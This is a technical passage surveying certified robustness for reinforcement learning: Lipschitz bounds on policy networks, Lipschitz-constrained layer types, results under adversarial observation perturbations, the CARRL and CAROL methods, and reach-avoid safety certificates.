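How well a Lipschitz constant can be bounded depends on what is known about the function. The weights of a policy network are known, so an upper bound on L_π can be computed from them. The constant of a network that estimates Q can be bounded in the same way, but that bound applies only to the estimate, so a certificate for return also needs a bound η on the estimation error. If the environment is a simulator with known equations, a designer can bound their derivatives over a region to obtain L_r and L_p. For a physical robot, only recorded transitions are available, so L_r and L_p remain assumptions.

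### Bounding the constant of a network

Computing a network's exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard. The usual upper bound is the product of the norms of the weight matrices, since common activation functions have Lipschitz constants of at most 1.

Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, give a small example of how loose this product can be. The network has two hidden units,

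h₁ = max(0, 4x₁ − x₂) and h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁),

and its output is h₁ + 2h₂. Distances are sums of absolute changes. Raising x₁ by 1 changes h₁ by up to 4 and h₂ by up to 1, so the first layer has norm 5. The second layer has norm 2, and the product is 10. This charges all five units of change at the weight of h₂, although four of them pass through h₁, which has weight 1. Weighting each hidden unit by its effect on the output gives 4·1 + 1·2 = 6.

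The bound of 6 still doesn't account for signs. When both units are active, raising x₁ raises h₁ and lowers h₂, so the output changes by only 4 − 2 = 2. Badings and colleagues use the fact that max(0, x) is half of x plus half of |x|. For the linear half, they can multiply the matrices before taking the norm, which gives 2. The |x| half still gives 6, so the average is a bound of 4. This is the exact constant, because near x = (1, 0) only h₁ is active and the output has slope 4 in x₁.

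Instead of bounding a finished network, a designer can build one whose constant cannot exceed a chosen value. SortRL does this for the maximum norm. For the Euclidean norm, Barbara, Wang and Manchester (2024), in *On Robust Reinforcement Learning with Lipschitz-Bounded Policy Networks*, compared four kinds of layer:

- Spectral normalization divides a weight matrix by its largest singular value, the most it can stretch any vector. Other directions may shrink a great deal, and over several layers the network can become much flatter than its bound.
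- Almost-orthogonal (AOL) layers rescale the columns of the matrix so that its norm is at most 1. Training tends to bring the singular values close to 1.
- Cayley layers use an orthogonal matrix, which preserves all distances.
- Sandwich layers place an activation function between two matrices and bound the combination. The separate matrices may have norms above 1, so these layers can represent more functions.

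A stack of such layers has a Lipschitz constant of 1. The Sandwich policies multiply the input and the output by √L each, which raises the constant to any chosen L.

### Smooth policies under attack

Barbara and colleagues trained agents to swing a pendulum upright with a torque between −1 and 1 newton-metres. Ordinary policies switched abruptly between the two extremes and earned an average reward of −153, where 0 is the best possible. Sandwich policies with a Lipschitz bound of 4 changed the torque more gradually and earned −157. The researchers then used gradients through the simulator to find harmful perturbations of Euclidean size 0.11. Under these perturbations, the ordinary policy could no longer hold the pendulum upright, while the Sandwich policy kept it there with small oscillations. Delaying the observations by 0.1 seconds had a similar effect on the ordinary policy. Sandwich policies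 with a bound of 3 performed worse, probably because no policy that smooth can do the task well.

The bound proves that a perturbation of size 0.11 changes the smooth policy's output by at most 4 × 0.11 = 0.44. It doesn't certify the return. The general condition for that is γL_p(1 + L_π) < 1, which with L_π = 4 would require γ to be below 0.2 even if L_p were only 1. The pendulum result therefore measures robustness only to the attacks the researchers tried.

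The table compares all four layers with an ordinary convolutional network in the Atari game Pong. It lists the estimated lower bound on each network's constant, the score without an attack, and the average size of the smallest Euclidean attack that made the agent lose. The attack sizes only make sense if they are measured in grey levels from 0 to 255.

| Network | Proven bound | Estimated lower bound | Score, no attack | Attack needed to win |
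|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | none | 738 | 20.1 | 19.5 |
| Spectral normalization | 10 | 2.8 | −19.4 | – |
| Spectral normalization | 60 | 24.7 | 1.2 | 9.8 |
| AOL | 10 | 3.0 | −16.9 | – |
| AOL | 60 | 15.3 | 1.3 | 19.2 |
| Cayley | 10 | 9.0 | 17.8 | 154 |
| Cayley | 60 | 34.8 | 20.6 | 67.4 |
| Sandwich | 10 | 6.9 | 19.5 | over 200 |
| Sandwich | 60 | 28.0 | 20.6 | 58.1 |

A small Lipschitz constant did not by itself make a policy robust. By this estimate, the spectrally normalized network with a bound of 60 was far smoother than the ordinary network, yet it lost to an attack half as large as the one that beat the ordinary network. It barely won its games without an attack, so a small drop in score took it below zero. With a bound of 10, Sandwich policies did better than Cayley policies even though the Cayley bound was tighter. Barbara and colleagues attribute this to the wider range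 of functions that Sandwich layers can represent.

The successful Euclidean attacks were meant to make the opponent's paddle appear elsewhere and to hide the puck. Barbara and colleagues could not differentiate through the game, so they designed their attacks to change the network's output at each step rather than to lower the score directly. A stronger attack might succeed with a smaller perturbation.

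### What smoothness costs in return

Smoothness also reduced the return of Wu, Jin and colleagues' behaviour-cloning policies only slightly. Other ways of making agents robust have reduced return far more. *On the Tension between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (Li, Lv and colleagues, 2025) compared ordinary training with training against the strongest adversary, neither with a Lipschitz bound. The table shows mean returns, and its last two columns give the lowest result over six kinds of perturbation.

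| Task and ε | Ordinary, no attack | Robust, no attack | Ordinary, worst | Robust, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, 0.075 | 3,081 | 2,101 | 79 | 1,001 |
| Walker2d, 0.05 | 4,662 | 2,095 | 336 | 1,270 |
| HalfCheetah, 0.15 | 5,048 | 1,412 | −213 | 1,079 |
| Ant, 0.15 | 5,381 | 1,709 | −3,107 | 1,648 |

Robust training lowered the return by 32% to 72% when there was no attack. Li and colleagues argue that this loss is not inherent in the problem, since the best ordinary policy is also the best robust one if the adversary can show the agent only states with the same optimal action as the true state. Gradient methods can miss that policy because they can stop wherever the gradient vanishes, and according to the paper, the strongest adversary creates many such points with low returns. Li and colleagues propose adjusting the adversary's strength during training and report that this consistently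 beats ordinary robust training.

A loss of return can therefore have two causes. The pendulum policies with a bound of 3 probably failed because the constraint excluded every good policy. Barbara and colleagues suspect that their Sandwich policies for Pong with a bound of 5 needed more training.

### Contact and collision

A smooth policy does not help if the environment's dynamics are discontinuous. Suppose a puck travels at speed v toward the edge of a paddle. It keeps going if it is slightly too high and bounces back if it is slightly lower. Two pucks a distance δ apart on either side of this threshold end up with velocities that differ by 2v. The ratio 2v/δ grows without bound as δ shrinks, so L_p is infinite. The optimal value may also be discontinuous, because the agent loses a point if the puck gets past the paddle but not if it bounces back.

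A local constant helps where the puck will clearly hit or clearly miss. But the certified radius cannot exceed the size of the region where the constant holds, as with Hein and Andriushchenko's local bounds for classifiers. A certificate for return also needs such a region around every later state the attacked agent may reach.

Some jumps are only temporary. If two balls fall onto a flat floor from slightly different heights, one can have bounced by the end of a time step while the other is still falling. Their velocities then differ by twice their speed, so the one-step constant is again infinite. A moment later both balls have bounced and their states are close again. A distance that treats the instants just before and just after impact as the same state removes this jump. It does not remove the jump at the edge of a paddle, because the two pucks continue on different paths.

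Randomness in the environment can also make the constant finite. If Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ shifts the puck's height before it arrives, the probability of a hit changes by at most 0.4/σ per unit of height. The jump then contributes at most 0.8v/σ to L_p, which is still very large if σ is small.

### Episode endings and sparse rewards

In the cart-and-pole task, the agent earns 1 per step until the pole leans more than 12 degrees, which ends the episode. If we model the ending as a state that earns nothing and never changes, the reward and the next state both jump at 12 degrees, so L_r and L_p are infinite. The agent may still have most of its return to earn when the pole leans 11.9 degrees and is swinging back, but it earns nothing more once the pole leans 12.1 degrees.

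The bound can still hold with local constants if neither the undisturbed nor the attacked agent comes near the limit, which rules out agents that recover from near-falls. For deterministic transitions with L_p = 0.9 and L_π = 0.1, the attacked trajectory stays within 9ε of the undisturbed one. If the undisturbed path stays at least 0.1 from the limit, an attack smaller than 0.011 cannot end the episode early. The constants then have to hold only inside the region where the episode continues.

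A sparse reward, such as 1 for reaching a goal and 0 everywhere else, makes L_r infinite at the edge of the goal. With deterministic motion, the optimal value also has jumps throughout the state space, because the number of steps to the goal is a whole number. For example, the value drops from γ⁵⁰ to γ⁵¹ where the goal becomes one step farther away. Between jumps the value is constant, so the local Lipschitz constant is zero and the radius equals the distance to the nearest jump.

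A designer can replace the sharp edge with a ramp. If the reward rises from 0 to 1 over a distance of 0.1, then L_r = 10, and the running example gives L_Q = 69. Far from the goal, however, discounting makes all values small, and with them the value gap. For a gap of 0.004, the certified action radius would be only 0.00003. A local constant improves this greatly. If no reward is within reach for the next 50 steps, two nearby states can differ only in later rewards, so the slope is at most

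L_r · (γL_p)⁵⁰ / (1 − γL_p),

or about 0.027. The radius rises to about 0.07, provided that every state within this distance is also at least 50 steps from a reward. If γL_p is above 1, the factor (γL_p)⁵⁰ grows instead of shrinking, and this rescue fails.

### When the state is an image

When states are images compared pixel by pixel, the constants may be finite but of little use. Once a puck's old and new positions no longer overlap, the Euclidean distance between the two images is the same whether the puck has moved 5 pixels or 50. Suppose the puck covers eight pixels and is 150 grey levels brighter than the background. Any such move changes 16 pixels, a Euclidean distance of 600. Brightening every pixel of an Atari screen by about three grey levels moves the image almost as far without changing anything in the game.

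Most perturbed images are not frames that the game can produce, so they have no rewards, transitions or true action values. The environment's Lipschitz constants therefore cannot limit how the agent responds to them. Only the network's own Lipschitz constant applies, and it guarantees that a small enough perturbation won't change the agent's action, whether or not that action is good.

One can instead measure the environment's constants in physical coordinates, such as the positions of the puck and paddles. If a perception network turns images into coordinates and has Lipschitz constant L_o, an image perturbation of size ε moves the estimated coordinates by at most L_o·ε. The certificates for states then apply with ε replaced by L_o·ε plus the network's error on unperturbed images. One can measure this last error on examples, but again cannot easily prove a bound on it.

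### CARRL: choosing the best worst case

A Lipschitz constant summarizes a whole region with a single slope. Another approach is to follow the set of possible inputs through the network and bound the outputs directly. CARRL, the method in *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Everett, Lütjens and How, 2020), does this with an already trained Q-network. For each action a, it computes a lower bound Q_l(a) on the network's output over all true states within ε of the observation, and can also compute an upper bound Q_u(a). The agent takes the action with the highest lower bound.

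The bounds come from replacing each activation function with straight lines. If the input z to a unit max(0, z) lies between −1 and 3, the output lies between the lines 0.75z and 0.75(z + 1). At z = −1, the lower line gives −0.75, but the true output is 0. Such errors accumulate through the layers and grow with ε. In one example, Everett and colleagues found a lowest output of 0.30 by sampling, while the lower bound was 0.16.

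The chosen action b loses at most

C = max_a Q_u(a) − Q_l(b)

compared with the best action at the unknown true state. This assumes that the network's output equals the optimal Q*. If it may be off by α, the bound grows by 2α. With exact bounds on the outputs, C is at most 2L_Qε, the cost per step in the earlier return certificate, and it is smaller wherever the action values are flatter. By the performance-difference identity, an agent with C ≤ c at every step loses at most c/(1 − γ) compared with an optimal agent.

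Everett and colleagues acknowledge that a trained network will not match Q* exactly. The gap is unavoidable where Q* jumps, because a continuous network must be off by at least J/2 near a jump of size J. Such jumps occur in tasks like their simulation, where a robot earns 1 for reaching its goal and −0.25 for hitting a pedestrian.

The reported CARRL results are rewards under attack. In the cart-and-pole task, an attack of size 0.075 lowered the ordinary agent's reward from 200 to 105, and CARRL with ε = 0.1 restored it to 200. In the pedestrian task, CARRL reduced collisions, but rewards dropped once ε exceeded about 0.2. At ε = 2, the robot ran away and never reached its goal. The attacks were designed for an agent that treats its observations as correct, so they did not test CARRL against an adversary that knows its decision rule.

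For Pong, Everett and colleagues measured perturbations by how far the ball moved rather than by differences in pixel values. Their adversary moved the ball down by up to seven pixels, and the agent evaluated its network for every position where the ball might actually be. The agent performed best when it allowed for a shift about as large as the adversary's. This distance reflects the state of the game, but the guarantee covers no other change to the image.

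Acting took longer, though not prohibitively so. One decision in the cart-and-pole task took 0.68 milliseconds instead of 0.24.

### CAROL: following sets through a whole episode

CARRL relies on Q to account for the future. *Certifiably Robust Reinforcement Learning through Model-Based Abstract Interpretation* (Yang, Anderson and Chaudhuri) instead tracks the set of possible states from step to step. Its method, CAROL, learns a model of the environment along with the policy. It then uses abstract interpretation, a program verification technique that replaces individual values with sets certain to contain them. In the simplest version, each set is a box with a lower and upper limit for every coordinate.

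Yang and colleagues illustrate this with an example in which the state s starts at 1, the policy chooses an action a equal to the observed state, and an adversary can shift each observation by up to 0.5. The reward is s + a, and the next state is s + a plus noise with mean zero. The first observation lies between 0.5 and 1.5. Ignoring the noise, the first reward and the next state therefore lie between 1.5 and 2.5, the second observation between 1 and 3, and the second reward between 2.5 and 5.5. The two rewards sum to at least 4 on average, compared with 6 without an attack.

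Boxes work well in this example because the policy pushes the state away from zero, but they can be very loose for a stabilizing policy. If s lies between −1 and 1 and a = −0.5s, then s + a lies between −0.5 and 0.5. Separate boxes for s and a allow s + a to range from −1.5 to 1.5, because they don't capture that a opposes s. The constant L_p(1 + L_π) is loose for the same reason. For evaluation, Yang and colleagues use tighter linear bounds, but overestimates still build up.

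To allow for mistakes in the learned model, CAROL enlarges the set at every step by ε_E, a bound on the model's error that may fail with probability δ_E. Let R̂ be the average worst-case return over N simulated episodes of T steps, and let Var be the variance of these worst-case returns. The theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected return under the worst attack is at least

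R̂ − √(Var/(Nδ)) − (1 − (1 − δ_E)^T) · C,

where C depends on the largest possible model error and on Lipschitz constants of the model, policy and reward.

The proof has a gap because it omits the direct effect of the state on the next state. It lets an error in the state grow by a factor of L_E·L_π per step, where L_E and L_π are the Lipschitz constants of the model and the policy. This factor covers only the error that passes through the action, and it should be L_E(1 + L_π). With a constant policy, for example, L_π is zero, so the printed formula implies that errors never accumulate, although small model errors at every step can add up.

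The experiments also do not meet the theorem's requirements. Yang and colleagues estimate ε_E from states visited by random policies and choose a value that covers 90% of the errors. At that coverage, the factor in front of C is 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65 for T = 10. The published results show R̂ averaged over 25 starting states, before either deduction. At 95% confidence, the sampling deduction alone would be about 0.9 standard deviations.

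CAROL had higher values of R̂ than other methods on four simulated walking and running tasks, but only over short horizons. The policies were trained with perturbations of 0.05 to 0.075, whereas the certificates covered perturbations of 1/255, or about 0.004. Even for these smaller perturbations, CAROL could not certify a good return on Ant once the horizon reached 10 steps, or on HalfCheetah at 20. Full episodes in these tasks can last 1,000 steps.

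The trained policies did well at the larger perturbation sizes against an attack that tries to change the action as much as possible. On Ant, CAROL's return fell only from 5,697 to 5,362, while the return of the algorithm it builds on fell from 4,052 to 406. On HalfCheetah, CAROL scored higher than that algorithm under attack (3,962 versus 2,315) but lower without an attack (5,822 versus 7,706).

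### Certifying safety instead of return

If the property to preserve is safety, the constants enter differently. In a reach-avoid problem, the agent has to reach a target without entering an unsafe region. Li, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiable Reachability Learning Using a New Lipschitz Continuous Value Function*, describe the target with a function r that is positive exactly inside it, and the safe region with a function c that is positive exactly where the agent is safe. A trajectory that reaches the target at step t gets the score

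min{ γᵗr(x_t), min over τ ≤ t of γ^τ c(x_τ) }.

The value of a state is the highest such score, over all t, that a policy can guarantee against the worst disturbance. It is positive exactly when the agent can reach the target safely.

If the dynamics have Lipschitz constant L_f and γL_f < 1, this value has Lipschitz constant max(L_r, L_c), where L_r and L_c are the constants of r and c. This bound is not divided by 1 − γL_f because a minimum or maximum does not add up differences from many steps, as a return does. The designer may also choose γ freely, because a smaller γ changes the values but not their signs. In an ordinary MDP, a smaller γ changes the agent's objective.

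Li and colleagues illustrate the benefit with the system x′ = 1.01x + 0.01(u + d), where the control u is at most 1 in size and the disturbance d at most 0.5. The target is below −1 and the unsafe region starts at −2. The agent can always reach the target from just below x = 0.5, but the worst disturbance can prevent this from 0.5 or above. Without discounting, the value therefore jumps at x = 0.5, but it is Lipschitz for any γ below 1/1.01. If γ is very small, safe states that take a long time to reach the target have values close to zero, and small numerical errors can make them look unsafe.

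A trained network only approximates this value, so Li and colleagues certify states separately. They simulate the policy without disturbances, record its controls, and bound how far the real system can stray if it applies the same controls. An initial error of ε grows to at most L_fᵗ·ε after t steps, plus the accumulated effect of the disturbances. If every state within this distance of the simulated trajectory is safe and the system is certain to reach the target, the certificate holds for all starting states within ε of the simulated start.

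This also gives limited protection against observation attacks. If the first observation is off by at most ε, the recorded controls still work, and later attacks have no effect because the agent no longer uses its observations. But the error bound grows quickly in unstable systems. With L_f = 1.1, it is about 4 times the initial error after 15 steps and 17 times after 30.

A second method can certify more states by replacing the Lipschitz bounds on r and c with an optimization over possible trajectories. In simulations of drone racing and highway overtaking, every sampled start from a certified state succeeded. Starts from states that the network merely classified as safe succeeded 89% of the time in drone racing and 99% of the time in highway overtaking. Real drones also succeeded from 50 certified starts, after the researchers excluded crashes that they attributed to low batteries and motion-tracking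 failures. The certificate does not cover such failures, although a deployed drone would face them.

Badings and colleagues certify the probability of safety when the environment is random. They look for a function V that is at most 1 at every starting state and at least 1/(1 − ρ) at every unsafe state. Its expected value must also fall at each step until the agent reaches the target. Because V falls on average, it is unlikely to rise to 1/(1 − ρ), so the agent reaches the target safely with probability at least ρ.

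A computer can check the expected fall only at finitely many points. To cover a cell of size t around each point, the fall there must exceed t·K, where

K = L_V · L_f · (1 + L_π)

and L_V is the constant of V. The familiar factor L_f(1 + L_π) appears again, but it doesn't have to be below 1. A larger value only requires a finer grid, though in many dimensions a fine grid soon has too many points to check.

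High safety requirements make V steep. If a starting state is at distance 1 from an unsafe state and ρ is 0.9999, then V must rise by 9,999 between them. Badings and colleagues therefore work with the logarithm of V, which must rise by only 9.2. They report proofs for probabilities as high as 99.9999%.

Their agent sees the true state, but the same argument yields a radius for observation attacks. A perturbation of size ε changes the action by at most L_π·ε, and therefore raises the expected next value of V by at most L_V·L_f·L_π·ε. If V falls by at least m more than necessary at every state where the condition applies, the guarantee survives all attacks smaller than

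m / (L_V · L_f · L_π).

With m = 0.1, L_V = 10, L_f = 1 and L_π = 4, this radius is 0.0025. The radius remains valid even if the adversary adapts, because the condition bounds the expected value at each step regardless of earlier steps.
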